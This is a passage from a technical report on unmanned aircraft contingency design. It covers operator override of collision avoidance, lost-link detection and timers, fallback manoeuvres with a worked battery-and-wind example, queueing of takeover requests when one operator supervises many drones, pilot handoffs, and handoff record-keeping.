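The argument against letting operators override collision avoidance is strongest when two aircraft coordinate their manoeuvres. Their systems can coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends, but this works only if both comply. In July 2002, two airliners collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. One crew had followed a controller's instruction to descend although its TCAS advisory was to climb, while the other crew was descending as its own advisory required. An unmanned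 aircraft would be more predictable to everyone around it if its operator could not override a coordinated manoeuvre in the last seconds before a potential collision.

### Where a lock might be justified

The NASA results are evidence against a general lock, which would have blocked many of the terrain overrides. In eight of the hover encounters, the pilot had an aircraft above and ground or obstacles below, and software that considers only traffic would give the wrong command every time. Auto GCAS, the fighter software described earlier, has an easier problem because its recovery always takes the aircraft away from the hazard it measures.

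A narrow lock on operator commands is easier to defend. It would apply only to an advisory coordinated with another aircraft, and only when the software has current data on terrain and obstacles as well as traffic. It would begin when a new command could no longer produce a better result, and end as soon as the aircraft had passed each other. While active, it need not block every command. The operator could still add a turn to a climb, for example, but could not change the climb to a descent.

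None of these studies tested a lock with remote operators, so the 12-second figure is only a starting point. The right value depends on the aircraft's climb rate and the delay on its link. With a five-second delay each way, an operator would see the conflict five seconds late, and the command would take another five seconds to arrive. The operator would therefore lose the ability to change the outcome about 22 seconds before closest approach, even if the rules give the operator final authority. The control station should show when that moment will come.

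## What the aircraft does when no one can answer

When no command comes, the aircraft has to carry out its default action. The right action depends partly on whether anyone on the ground could still answer.

### Telling a silent operator from a lost link

If the link works but the operator doesn't respond, the aircraft can repeat its request and a colleague can reply. Repeating the request is pointless once the link is lost. Aircraft usually distinguish the two cases using heartbeats, short messages that the control station sends at regular intervals. ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* settings for multicopters treat the ground station as lost after five seconds without a heartbeat, unless the user changes the limit.

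A heartbeat signal shows only that whatever sends it is still running. On 14 February 2025, a twin-engined Tekever AR5 was flying from Lydd Airport in south-east England when its control unit lost mains power. *Tekever AR5 Evolution MK 2.3, G-TEKG* (2025), a bulletin from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), reports that the backup supply had less than six minutes of battery left and that starting a petrol generator did not help. The crew made an urgency call to air traffic control and borrowed a backup supply from the next control unit, but the plugs were unlabelled. The crew took 18 minutes to restore limited control, then landed the aircraft normally.

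The aircraft could return to base by itself if it lost its link. But it flew a holding pattern instead, because it was still receiving a heartbeat signal even though the control systems behind that signal had lost power. It would have kept circling until someone restored communications or switched the heartbeat off. The company later found that a circuit breaker had tripped, probably when someone unplugged a laptop, and that resetting it would have restored power.

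The incident did no damage, but a drone with 15 minutes of battery would have run out while it circled. To avoid this, the aircraft could look for three separate signs of life:

| Heartbeat arrives | Control software reports that it works | Operator presses a key when asked | Likely state | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Operator present | Wait for the decision until the deadline |
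| Yes | Yes | No | Operator silent | Alert a colleague, then take the default action |
| Yes | No | No | Control station failed | Treat as a lost link |
| No | No | No | Link lost | Start the lost-link timer |

The operator on the ground can run a similar check. If status reports still arrive but the aircraft doesn't confirm commands, the uplink has probably failed. If the reports stop, they can phone air traffic control and ask whether the aircraft is still visible and what its transponder is sending.

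If the link fails only from aircraft to ground, the operator's screen freezes, but the aircraft keeps receiving heartbeats and so does not respond to the failure. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* describes an optional setting for this case, which also triggers the failsafe when the aircraft's radio reports that the ground is receiving nothing. This setting seems sensible for any flight beyond the operator's sight.

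Controllers learn of a lost link from a transponder code, 7400. *Proposal on Issuance of a Secondary Surveillance Radar SSR Special Purpose Code* (2020), by CANSO, the association of air traffic service providers, explains why the existing codes did not fit. Code 7600 means the aircraft has lost voice radio, but an aircraft with a lost link has lost more than that. Code 7700 signals an emergency, which the aircraft is not yet in because its automation still has it under control. A separate code also leaves a way to report a later engine failure. If the link works but the operator is silent, the aircraft should keep its normal code while a colleague might still answer. If nobody does, the aircraft will not follow the controller's instructions, and 7400 describes its situation more accurately.

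### From the first missed message to the fallback

Links often fade in and out before they fail, so the aircraft should not turn for home at the first gap. Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, in *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, a 2024 NASA study, divide the event into stages:

1. The link degrades, and a timer runs in case it recovers. A 2020 working paper for an International Civil Aviation Organization panel set this at 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport and 240 seconds elsewhere.
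2. When the timer expires, the aircraft declares a lost link and changes its transponder code to 7400.
3. The aircraft generally continues on its current route for a set period, so that controllers can move other traffic.
4. It then flies the fallback manoeuvre, which may mean continuing to the destination, holding or diverting.
5. If the link returns, the operator and the controller agree on how to resume normal flight.

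The third stage needs to be longer than a drone designer might expect. *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements* (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2020) describes an FAA simulation in which en-route controllers received the aircraft's lost-link route one or four minutes after the code appeared. The aircraft made its first turn two or four minutes after they received the route. Controllers could tolerate waiting four minutes for the route but wanted at least four more before the turn. When they had only two, the aircraft often turned before they had entered its new route into their system. Thompson and colleagues recommend giving controllers the route within two minutes and allowing at least four more before any turn.

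With the 240-second timer added, the aircraft may fly straight on for ten minutes, covering nearly 27 nautical miles at 160 knots. The fuel plan has to include that distance.

IFATCA's *Communication Failure Policy Review* (2025) applies the same reasoning to voice radio failures, which both the pilot and the controller may fail to notice at first. It also notes that a remote pilot who has lost the command link can often still reach the controller by other means, such as telephone. The call cannot change the aircraft's path, so the aircraft must stay on its contingency route, but the pilot can tell the controller what that route is.

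Small drones use shorter timers because they carry less energy and mostly fly below other traffic. The timer may also depend on the job. In an archived manual from the delivery company DroneUp, the drone waits 45 seconds and returns home if its winch is locked. If a parcel is still on the line, the drone allows 30 seconds for the delivery to finish and another 30 to wind in the cable. If the winch is still unlocked after 105 seconds, the drone lets the cable run out and goes home.

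### Comparing the fallback manoeuvres

The ratings below are rough, and a particular route can change any of them.

| Manoeuvre | Energy needed | Risk to people below | Predictability for controllers | Dependence on satellite navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the route | Already in the flight plan | As planned, if the landing site is clear | High, because they have the plan | High |
| Hold | Rises every minute | Low over empty ground | High at an agreed point, poor elsewhere | High, since the circle drifts without it |
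| Return | Depends on distance and wind | Low along the outbound route, unknown on a direct line | Poor if the aircraft turns against the traffic flow | High |
| Divert | Usually less than returning | Depends on the approach to the site | Good if they know the site in advance | High |
| Land at once | Very low | High over a town or road | Poor for a large aircraft at altitude | Low for descending, high for finding a chosen spot |
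| End the flight | Almost none | Highest, unless the ground is empty | Poor | None, though a false position can trigger it |

A predictable route can still be a bad one. Sakakeeny and colleagues simulated Cessna 208 cargo flights into Fort Worth Alliance Airport, with 11 aircraft on each of nine routes through recorded traffic. Under US guidance published in 2023, an aircraft that has not yet joined a standard arrival route should fly to the point where its published approach begins, then land. For flights from Shreveport, this path crossed directly over Dallas-Fort Worth International.

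The median flight on that route came within three nautical miles and 1,000 feet of six other aircraft. Keeping to the original route reduced this to five, and a detour around the busy area reduced it to three. The other aircraft were recorded traffic and could not react, so each one counted would have had to move. But the detour is longer, so an aircraft low on fuel might not be able to fly it. Flights on the same route could also meet very different numbers of aircraft by chance.

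Returning home is a common default for small drones, but a drone may crash if its battery is too weak for the trip. Unmanned Airspace's *UK's AAIB publishes reports on UAS accidents* quotes the investigation of a 28 kg drone that was returning to land after a low-voltage warning. The operating company had changed the warning threshold to 42 volts. Soon after the warning, the battery became too weak for controlled flight, and the drone fell almost freely onto an occupied boat. It hit with an estimated 13,700 joules, enough to have killed anyone it struck. An immediate controlled descent would have been more likely to end safely, if there was clear ground within reach.

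Wind can prevent a drone from returning even when its battery still has charge. CHIRP's *AAIB-27040 accident report extract* describes a police drone flying over the English town of Poole. One of its two batteries disconnected shortly after take-off, which limited its top speed, and the wind at 400 feet then exceeded that speed. The drone drifted out of sight and lost its link. When the remaining battery ran low, the drone began an automatic landing and hit the wall of a house.

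Ending the flight has its own dangers. At a drone show in Durham in March 2025, one of 540 drones climbed out of its permitted area, and its motors cut automatically at 196 metres. According to the AAIB, it landed in a hedge 50 metres outside the zone the organisers had kept clear. Vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had corrupted its satellite position and altitude estimates. Cutting the motors stopped the drone from flying further, but the clear zone was too small for a fall from that height and position.

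### Choosing between plans on board

Contingency management software could choose a fallback that suits the situation instead of always using the same one. In a paper for the 2026 EuroGNC conference, Nagarajan and colleagues use three kinds of flight to work out what such software would need.

One drone delivers spare parts from the German coast to an offshore wind farm. It needs permission to enter the farm, chooses from approved routes inside it, and circles if the turbine is not ready. In an emergency, it can return home or, as a last resort, crash deliberately into the sea to protect people and turbines.

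Another drone carries cargo between regional airports and has an alternate airport available. Ground services supply most of the information it needs to replan.

The hardest case is humanitarian aid. The drone may have several drop sites, no airport at its destination and little outside help. It cannot safely crash on purpose because nobody has identified an empty area, and the aid agency may need the aircraft again.

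From these cases, Nagarajan and colleagues derive three requirements. The software must respond to:

- changes outside the aircraft, such as weather, other traffic or a new no-fly zone
- changes in the aircraft itself, such as a lost link, a failing engine or a stuck payload
- the loss of a goal, such as a blocked airport or people standing in the drop zone.

Each requirement calls for both a tactical response and a strategic one. Gliding towards a field after an engine failure is tactical. Cancelling one of three deliveries so the aircraft can get home is strategic, because it changes the goals of the flight. Nagarajan and colleagues found plenty of research on routes and emergency landings, but little on software that can revise the goals.

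Under one proposal, the aircraft generates several plans, evaluates each for mission success and its own survival, and then carries out the best. In the proposal's only example of ranking, two plans both achieve every goal, and the one that keeps an extra landing site within reach ranks higher.

That rule is sensible but leaves difficult comparisons open, such as whether a plan that completes every delivery with no spare landing site is better than one that abandons a delivery and keeps two. Counting sites can also mislead, since two airfields under the same fog are little better than one. A workable system would probably reject any plan that put people at unacceptable risk, then rank the rest by the aircraft's chances of survival, and consider the delivery last. The proposal is still a design that the team has yet to build and fly.

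Nagarajan and colleagues also argue that losing the operator should not be critical for a highly autonomous aircraft if it keeps a connection to weather and airspace services or can replace them with its own sensors. This is reasonable for the flight itself, but it does not help a controller who needs the aircraft to turn.

### How a small drone's settings do the same job

Small drones rely on failsafes, stored responses that the user assigns to each kind of failure. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes a typical set. After most failures, the drone holds for a set time so the user can notice and intervene, then carries out the chosen action. In order of increasing severity, the actions are warn, hold, return, land, stop the motors, and end the flight. If two failures call for different actions, the drone takes the more severe one.

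The aircraft follows a fixed order of actions instead of evaluating plans. Landing always takes priority over returning, even when the drone is above a motorway. The order also reflects a choice about what to protect. ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration* explains that its normal failsafes are designed to save the aircraft, while an advanced set, written for a competition, is designed to keep the flight safe within a defined area.

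One PX4 setting comes closer to real planning. It estimates how long the drone needs to get back, adds a safety margin and starts the return when the remaining flight time falls to that total. It can also compare home with the nearest suitable alternative landing point. But if the software has no estimate of the remaining flight time, the return never triggers and the user gets no warning. This can happen because nobody entered the battery's capacity.

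### A worked decision

Suppose a delivery drone loses its link 15 km from home, with 3 km left to its destination. It flies at 20 metres a second through the air, and a wind of 10 metres a second is blowing from home towards the destination. Its 500 watt-hour (Wh) battery is 70% full, which leaves 350 Wh. Cruising uses 900 watts, landing uses 20 Wh, and the company requires 50 Wh to be left after landing.

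The energy needed to reach a site is

E = P × d / g + L

where P is the cruising power, d the distance, g the speed over the ground and L the energy for landing. Flying into the wind, g is only 10 metres a second. With the wind behind, it is 30, and across the wind it is about 17. There is an alternative landing pad 6 km away, across the wind.

| Option | Time to get there | Energy, including landing | Left after landing |
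|---|---|---|---|
| Return home | 25 min | 395 Wh | −45 Wh |
| Continue to the destination | 1 min 40 s | 45 Wh | 305 Wh |
| Divert to the pad | 5 min 46 s | 107 Wh | 243 Wh |
| Land at once | – | 20 Wh | 330 Wh |

Returning is the worst choice. The battery would run out after 14 km, and the drone would come down at an unplanned site a kilometre short of home. In still air, it would have arrived with more than 140 Wh left. A failsafe set to start a return at 30% charge would not yet have triggered, even though the drone could no longer reach home.

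A rule that accounted for distance and wind would have turned the drone back about 12 km out, the last point from which it could get home with its reserve intact. Turning back would have been safe but unnecessary, because the destination was 6 km ahead with a tailwind. For one-way flights, the software needs to compare every landing site, not just measure the distance home.

The destination uses the least energy of the three sites, but suppose the operator normally checks the camera to make sure nobody is standing there. With the link down, the drone should divert to the pad, which has a fence. It can hold for nearly 13 minutes first in case the link recovers. If the drone can check the site with its own software, it could try the destination and, if it found people there, still reach the pad with about 180 Wh left, minus the energy used while looking. Of these plans, this one best fits the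 EuroGNC ranking rule because it keeps the delivery possible and a second landing site within reach.

The wind forecast matters more than the battery reading here. In a wind of 15 metres a second, diverting would take only 27 Wh more, but flying home would take 750 Wh, one and a half times the battery's full capacity. At 20 metres a second, the drone would make no progress towards home.

### What to settle before take-off

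The aircraft can choose only among options that someone has loaded and checked. Before the flight, the operating company needs to settle:

- the timers for each phase of flight
- the hold points, routes and heights, with enough clearance from terrain
- the landing sites, and what makes each one unavailable
- the energy reserve, and how the software allows for wind
- any areas where the aircraft may end its flight
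- which failure takes priority when two occur together
- who will call air traffic control, and on what number.

Controllers need the same plan. According to CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, a US controller who sees code 7400 looks up the procedure in the aircraft's approval documents and clears the way for it. If the aircraft then does something else, as the Predator B did near Nogales, the controller has cleared the wrong airspace.

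Settings that work separately can conflict when combined. PX4 allows an inner boundary that makes the drone hold before it reaches its outer limit, but it does not check whether the alternative landing points lie inside that inner boundary. A drone returning to a point outside it would trigger the boundary's failsafe on the way. Companies should use PX4's failsafe simulator to test every pair of failures that could plausibly happen together.

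The plan also goes out of date during the flight as the weather changes and landing sites close. While the link works, the control station should send updates and have the aircraft confirm which version it has.

### When something else fails during the fallback

A later failure can disable the fallback the aircraft is already using. Most fallbacks need a known position, so losing satellite navigation is especially serious. PX4 tries to return home, lands where it is if it cannot navigate there, and simply descends if it has no position at all. A fixed-wing aircraft first circles at a constant bank angle in case its position estimate recovers, and it can drift with the wind while it waits.

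When an aircraft has two problems at once, the more urgent one should keep priority even if the other starts later. ArduPilot's guide to plane failsafes warns about receivers that send preset commands when they lose the signal, because the autopilot mistakes these for real commands. If a drone is already landing because of a low battery and flies out of radio range, the preset command can cancel the landing and cause a crash.

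Sheyko, Kryvko and Shefer (2025), in *Enhancement ArduPlane Radio Failsafe Algorithm by Extending with a New Delegation Action*, tested an autopilot that tries to hand control to a second onboard computer when a small plane loses its radio signal. If the computer does not reply to three messages, the plane returns to its launch point. With a good connection between the two, the computer took over in less than a second in all five flights. When the researchers made the connection drop half of its messages, the computer took over in four of five flights, and the plane returned to its launch point in the other. With the computer switched off, the plane returned all five times.

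These tests took place over an open field with little radio interference. Sheyko and colleagues designed the system partly for places where jamming blocks both the radio and satellite navigation. There, the jamming that makes the earlier backups fail might also prevent the final one, returning to launch, from working.

An engine failure leaves much less time. Tekaslan and Atkins (2026), in *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning*, tested software that plans how a Cessna 182 without engine power can glide to a landing site near Washington, D.C. The software uses recorded flights to map where traffic is usually dense, adds helicopter routes and no-fly zones, and searches for a path that spends little time in those areas or above crowded neighbourhoods. In simulations that included only the airspace risks, planning took an average of 2.9 seconds on a laptop, during which an aircraft sinking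 at 700 feet a minute would lose about 34 feet.

The plans carried less combined risk than those from a standard method that joins turns and straight lines. But the traffic map came from part of a single day and did not show current aircraft positions. The test also assumed a steady, known wind and at least one landing site within reach. An unmanned aircraft would need to check throughout the flight that it can reach a site, because by the time the engine stops it may be too late to move within range of one.

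### When the link comes back

The operator may not be ready to fly when the link returns. Autopilots treat an early recovery differently from a late one. Planes running ArduPilot have a short failsafe, which by default makes them circle, followed by a long one, which sends them home. A plane that regains the signal while circling resumes what it was doing, but one already on its way home continues until the pilot selects another mode.

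If the pilot moves the mode switch while the link is down, the plane enters the new mode as soon as the signal returns. A pilot who tried several settings, hoping for a response, could therefore trigger the last one minutes later without meaning to. A safer design would discard every command sent during the outage and wait for a new one.

The link should also work steadily for a while before the aircraft relies on it. Some proposed procedures have the aircraft climb, or fly back to the last waypoint where the link worked. If it resumed its route at the first heartbeat message, it could descend behind the hill that had blocked the signal and lose the link again. Requiring perhaps 30 seconds of good reception would prevent most of these repeated losses and give the operator time to see where the aircraft is and what it is doing.

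The station should then offer only the options that are still available. If the link in the worked example returned halfway to the pad, the operator could still choose the destination, but "return home" should be unavailable. A large aircraft also needs the controller's agreement before it leaves the contingency route, because other traffic has been avoiding only that route. If the aircraft is already on final approach to a clear runway, the operator should normally let it land.

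## Handoffs when one operator supervises many aircraft

An operator may fail to answer a takeover request because they are already handling one from another aircraft. Someone supervising several aircraft can usually give full attention to only one at a time, so every request uses time that the others may need. An aircraft that has to wait keeps flying, and its time budget runs down as fast as it would if no operator were present.

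### Current ratios

Under US rules, one person needs a waiver to operate several small drones at once. In March, DroneXL (2026) reported that 14 public agencies, most of them police forces, had permission for one pilot to operate up to four Skydio X10 drones. According to Skydio's *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* (2026), the first approval went to the Las Vegas police in September 2025. Design & Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver Allowing One Pilot to Fly Up to Six* reports a limit of six for security drones made by Sunflower Labs. In food delivery, Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a magazine profile of a Flytrex pilot in Texas who watches up to ten drones at his busiest. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* for Wing and its certificate for Zipline, both delivery companies, also allow a pilot to operate more than one drone at a time.

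The pilots in these ratios do different kinds of work. A police pilot chooses what each drone looks at and can take manual control of any of the four with one click, which leaves the other three to their automation. The Flytrex pilot doesn't fly the drones but steps in when something goes wrong. Wing says its pilots oversee whole service areas and that individual flights need no human interaction. Ten delivery drones may be less work than two police drones. A ratio is of little use without knowing how often the aircraft need help and how long each request takes.

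### A simple queue

Suppose one operator supervises 24 aircraft, and each needs help once in ten hours, for two minutes. That makes 48 minutes of work in 600, so the operator is busy 8% of the time. If the requests are independent, about 8% of them arrive while the operator is helping another aircraft. In general,

ρ = N × s / T

where ρ is the share of time the operator is busy, N the number of aircraft, s the time each request takes and T the average time between requests from one aircraft.

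If every request takes exactly two minutes, a request that arrives while the operator is busy waits an average of s / [2(1 − ρ)], or about 65 seconds. That is longer than the 60 seconds between a caution alert and a resolution advisory. In ten hours, about two of the 24 requests would wait, one of them for more than a minute.

| Aircraft | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait if the operator is busy |
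|---|---|---|
| 24 | 8% | 65 s |
| 100 | 33% | 90 s |
| 200 | 67% | 3 min |
| 270 | 90% | 10 min |

False requests add to the operator's workload. In the earlier example, a fairly accurate detector sent ten false requests for every real one. If the operator needs 20 seconds to dismiss each false request, 24 aircraft take up 21% of the operator's time instead of 8%. Eliminating the false requests would free more time than halving the number of aircraft.

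Sharing aircraft between operators also reduces waiting. If two operators supervise 48 aircraft together and either can answer any request, a request waits only when both are busy, which happens about 1% of the time. This assumes that both know enough about all 48 aircraft to help immediately.

### When requests arrive together

Requests often share a cause. The Flytrex pilot's most common hazard is weather, and his drones all fly within three miles of where they take off, so a gust that affects one will probably reach the others.

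Suppose the same 24 requests all arrive at once because a storm crosses the area. The operator still has 48 minutes of work in ten hours, which is 8% of the time, but 23 of the 24 requests now have to wait. The average wait across all 24 is 23 minutes, and the last aircraft waits 46. Two operators sharing 48 aircraft would do no better if the storm reached all of them.

If each aircraft can safely hold for ten minutes, only the first five will get a decision in time. An operator who must decide for each aircraft separately might therefore manage 24 on an ordinary day but only five in a storm. In a network failure, every aircraft carries out its own fallback, and they may all need decisions at once when the link returns.

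The best remedy is to let the operator direct many aircraft with one decision. DroneXL describes commands that let a Skydio pilot pause all the drones, make them descend or send them back to land if a low-flying crewed aircraft appears. The control station can also group requests by cause, so the operator sees "14 drones: wind above limit" instead of 14 separate alarms.

A single order sent to several aircraft can be wrong for some of them. A return order that suits three drones may send a fourth into a headwind that its battery can't overcome. Each drone should check the order against its own energy and route before following it, and the operator can then deal with the exceptions.

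### The Oregon State and Wing evaluation

*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether supervising more drones makes a delivery pilot's job harder. The results cover six of the seven Wing pilots who took part, because the simulator had the wrong settings for the other one. The pilots used Wing's interface to supervise simulated deliveries over a 37-by-20-mile area around Dallas and Fort Worth, with a second screen showing crewed aircraft.

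Each pilot completed two one-hour trials. In the first, three pilots had 10 launch sites and three had 24, with about 30 drones in flight in both cases. In the second, all six had 24 launch sites and an average of 76 drones, with a peak of 96. Every trial alternated ten-minute periods of normal operations with three events: one crewed aircraft coming near, then two, then bad weather.

The researchers estimated workload from heart rate, breathing, eye movements, muscle activity and speech. On their scale of 0 to 100, a score of 60 or more means overload. The pilots also rated their own workload and, in each period, answered three questions that tested their situation awareness. One question was whether they expected to change the system's status in the next three minutes.

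| | 10 launch sites, fewer drones | 24 launch sites, fewer drones | 24 launch sites, more drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Average number of drones in flight | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Estimated workload | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Pilots' own rating, out of 100 | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

Workload hardly changed, and it stayed far below the predictions of the team's own model. The model assumed that

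w = a(1 + 0.5 ln n)

where w is the workload, a the workload from watching one drone and n the number of drones. Going from 30 drones to 76 should have raised workload by about 17%. The model predicted scores of 78 for the smaller numbers and 92 for the larger one, both well into overload.

The pilots answered every awareness question correctly during normal operations and when one crewed aircraft came near. When two came near, the pilots got 33 of 36 right. One pilot gave two of the three wrong answers, failing to identify the approaching aircraft in both trials, and the third was a "maybe". According to Aptima's account of a talk that Adams gave in 2025, workload was lowest in this condition, so a system that monitored only the pilots' workload would have given no warning of the drop in awareness.

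The pilots had more trouble with the weather. In the first trial, four of the six had not paused deliveries two minutes after the weather report turned bad, and three of them still gave a wrong answer after more than five minutes. The new report appeared as changed text on a slide, which is easier to miss than an alert, and the pilots did better in the second trial.

### What "no effect of number" means

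The results from Adams and colleagues indicate that watching 76 drones is about as much work as watching 30 when the drones are reliable and need no individual help. This is narrower than their claim to "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones harm a pilot's performance. The drones sent almost no requests to the queue, so adding more of them created almost no work. Pilots in the evaluation could only pause deliveries, but in service they can also order a drone to land immediately, though this is rare. The result is therefore weak evidence about handoffs, where each extra aircraft brings its own requests.

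Practice may also have hidden an effect of supervising more drones. Every pilot supervised the larger number second, after an hour with the smaller number, and Adams and colleagues attribute the better awareness scores to learning. They calculated that six pilots gave them an 89% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but a study of this size could easily miss a smaller effect or a rare lapse.

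Few other studies come close to this number of aircraft. *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (Adams, Uriarte and colleagues, 2022) reviewed about 100 papers for the FAA and found too little data to model workload for tasks with more than 10 to 15 aircraft. None of the papers was a field study of missions like those companies now plan. In her 2025 talk, Adams said that workload in swarm operations depended more on how much the operator had to communicate than on the number of aircraft. This fits the queue, where communication makes each request take longer.

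### Passing aircraft to a colleague

An overloaded operator can pass an aircraft to someone else. Wolter and Davikoff, in *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*, report a NASA tabletop study in which 13 specialists (three commercial pilots, three remote pilots, a dispatcher and six air traffic controllers) discussed how to do this with large cargo aircraft. Over eight days in May 2022, they worked through 25 scenarios in which one pilot controlled several aircraft. Only two scenarios were about handoffs, but the subject came up in nearly all of them.

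The researchers assumed that different pilots would handle the ground, airport and en-route phases of each flight. Each pilot would then know the local weather, routes and traffic, but every flight would be handed off several times. If one pilot kept an aircraft from take-off to landing, there would be fewer handoffs, but the company would have to find flights that fitted within a shift, and each pilot would have to keep track of more places.

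The specialists wanted the receiving pilot to know the airspace and have time to spare. They proposed seating pilots in "pods" by region, so that the next pilot could look over a colleague's shoulder before a planned handoff. For an unplanned handoff, software could estimate every pilot's workload and list the best candidates. The chosen pilot could review the flight before accepting it.

Planned handoffs would happen during quiet periods, such as near the boundary of a controller's sector, before the first radio call to the next controller. Controllers already transfer flights when they expect to give no immediate instructions, so the two pilots would have time to finish the handoff.

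Software would fill in a briefing checklist with the aircraft's position, altitude, speed, past and expected clearances, nearby traffic and any faults. The receiving pilot would still have to verify each item. The specialists also suggested that pilots keep running notes, which could capture events that a list of current values leaves out. These are all expert opinions that the study did not test in flight or simulation.

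### Which aircraft to pass

In most scenarios, the pilots preferred to keep the troubled aircraft themselves and hand off the healthy ones. A pilot who has been following a problem already understands it, and explaining it to another pilot takes time that may be short.

NASA's Langley Research Center takes the opposite approach with small drones. According to Aptima, Mike Politowicz of Langley told the July 2025 meeting that its operators hand off the "unhealthy" aircraft so that one person can concentrate on it. Langley assumes that the tasks involved are quick and also considers whether they need sustained attention.

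The number of aircraft may explain part of the disagreement. The tabletop study's examples had one pilot controlling two or five aircraft. To concentrate on one of N aircraft, a pilot must pass on the other N − 1. If briefing a colleague takes h for a healthy aircraft and t for the troubled one, keeping the troubled one is quicker when

(N − 1)h < t

Suppose handing over a healthy aircraft takes 20 seconds and handing over the troubled one takes two minutes. A pilot with three aircraft can hand over the two healthy ones in 40 seconds and keep the troubled one. A pilot with ten would need three minutes to hand over the nine healthy ones, so handing over the troubled one is quicker. If the station can transfer all the healthy aircraft together with one short briefing, keeping the troubled one can again be quicker.

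Other conditions matter too:

| Condition | Better choice |
|---|---|
| The problem takes longer to explain than to solve | Keep the troubled aircraft |
| The problem will need attention for a long time, and a colleague is free | Hand over the troubled aircraft |
| A healthy aircraft is on a busy approach, and the troubled one is en route | Hand over the troubled aircraft |
| The time budget is shorter than any briefing | Transfer nothing, and let the healthy aircraft fly on their automation |

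The tabletop specialists made the exception in the third row themselves. An aircraft approaching a major airport needs frequent action even when nothing is wrong, so it can be harder to hand over than a faulty one in quiet airspace. The last row covers most traffic conflicts, since a two-minute briefing would take longer than the time between the caution alert and the closest approach.

The specialists also suggested handing off tasks instead of aircraft. A colleague could take over the radio calls for a few minutes while the original pilot deals with the fault, and nobody would have to learn the details of a new flight.

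### Ranking competing requests

Answering requests in the order they arrive can leave an urgent one waiting behind one that isn't. Suppose a delivery drone requests help because its landing site is blocked. It can hover for another ten minutes, and the operator needs two minutes to choose a new site. Just after that request, a cargo drone needs an answer about traffic within 30 seconds. Helping the delivery drone first would make the answer to the cargo drone too late, but the operator can help both in time by answering the cargo drone first, in 17 seconds.

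When an operator has time to answer only one drone, they should consider more than deadlines and answer the one whose default action is more dangerous. Suppose two cargo drones each need an answer within 30 seconds and each answer takes 17 seconds, so the second answer would be four seconds late. If one drone can fly its own resolution advisory and the other has no automatic avoidance, the operator should answer the second drone first.

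The station should therefore rank requests by how much a timely answer would improve the outcome. Once the operator can no longer answer a request in time, the station should move it out of the queue and show what that aircraft will do instead. The tabletop specialists widely agreed on highlighting aircraft that need immediate attention, perhaps with a sound. A new request should interrupt one the operator is already handling only if the new one can't wait and the current one can, because the operator loses time when returning to a half-finished problem.

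### Load limits and reserve operators

A fixed limit on the number of aircraft is easy to enforce but doesn't account for what the aircraft are doing. A limit based on the specialists' workload estimate could change with traffic and weather. The specialists also thought pilots should be able to set their own limits, and they wanted dispatchers to warn of storms and runway closures so that pilots could hand off aircraft before becoming overloaded. Any such limit should allow for the largest number of requests that one event could cause, because average workload is a poor guide to workload during a storm.

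Scheduling can prevent some handoffs. In the 2022 FAA-funded project, Adams, Uriarte and colleagues modelled a supervisor with up to 100 delivery drones. In the last 20 minutes before a break, the supervisor received only deliveries that would finish before the break, so nobody had to take over a drone mid-flight. The total number of drones and the number launched at once often had the largest effects on the modelled workload, although most effects were small. Staggering launches would also spread out requests that tend to come at the same stage of a flight.

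The tabletop specialists gave little support to keeping standby pilots for emergencies, because idle staff defeat the purpose of having one pilot supervise many aircraft. They preferred to rely on colleagues with time to spare. That works for an isolated fault, but a storm will keep all the pilots in a regional pod busy at once. A pilot in another region is more likely to be free but needs a longer briefing.

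A company could use both, with colleagues in the pod handling single faults and one reserve pilot covering several regions. In a storm, the reserve pilot could take over the healthy aircraft leaving the area, because they require the least local knowledge. The arrangement would still fail if a network fault affected every region at once.

### When legal responsibility passes

The specialists could not agree on when legal responsibility should move from one pilot to the other. Wolter and Davikoff therefore use "remote pilot" only for the person in physical control of the aircraft. The aircraft's confirmation message marks exactly when control changes, but responsibility could reasonably pass earlier or later.

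Suppose the outgoing pilot forgets to mention falling oil pressure, and the engine fails 30 seconds after the handoff. If responsibility passes with control, the incoming pilot is responsible for a fault they had almost no time to find. Delaying the transfer of responsibility until the incoming pilot has checked the aircraft would leave the outgoing pilot responsible for a flight they can no longer control.

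An overlap would ease both problems. The incoming pilot would watch the flight for a while before taking control, and the outgoing pilot would keep watching for a while afterwards. Some of the specialists proposed this, but it lacked wide support because it occupies two people with one aircraft, which limits how many each can supervise. An overlap seems most worthwhile when the aircraft has a problem, because the incoming pilot is then most likely to have questions.

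Under the FAA's proposed Part 108, handing a drone from one flight coordinator to another might not transfer overall responsibility, which would stay with the operations supervisor. The company would still have to decide which coordinator must act at each moment. A workable rule would keep that duty with the outgoing coordinator until the incoming one has verified the checklist, and allow the aircraft to switch control only then.

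## Recording handoffs and showing that the protocol is safe

A company needs a record of who held control at each second and what that person could see. Without one, it may be unable to tell after a crash which of two coordinators was responsible, even if it has a sensible rule for when responsibility passes between them. Records from thousands of flights also show whether the protocol works.

### What to record

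Drones commonly log their position, speed and battery charge. Such a log shows that an aircraft turned right, but not whether the operator ordered the turn or the automation gave up waiting. A handoff record needs more:

- the trigger, with the raw measurements behind it, so that an engineer can rerun the calculation
- the software versions and settings on the aircraft and in the control station
- the request as the aircraft sent it, and as the screen displayed it
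- the time of every step, in the air and on the ground
- everything the operator pressed, including answers that the aircraft refused
- who held authority over each function before, during and after the handoff
- the default action, when it was due to start, and whether it did
- the outcome, including how much time was left.

The handoff record needs a separate entry for what the display showed, because the display can be wrong even when the messages behind it are right. In NASA's 2019 trial of automatic avoidance, the control station showed the automation as engaged when the automation was doing nothing. The display can be recorded by saving a screenshot every second, which produces only 120 images in two minutes.

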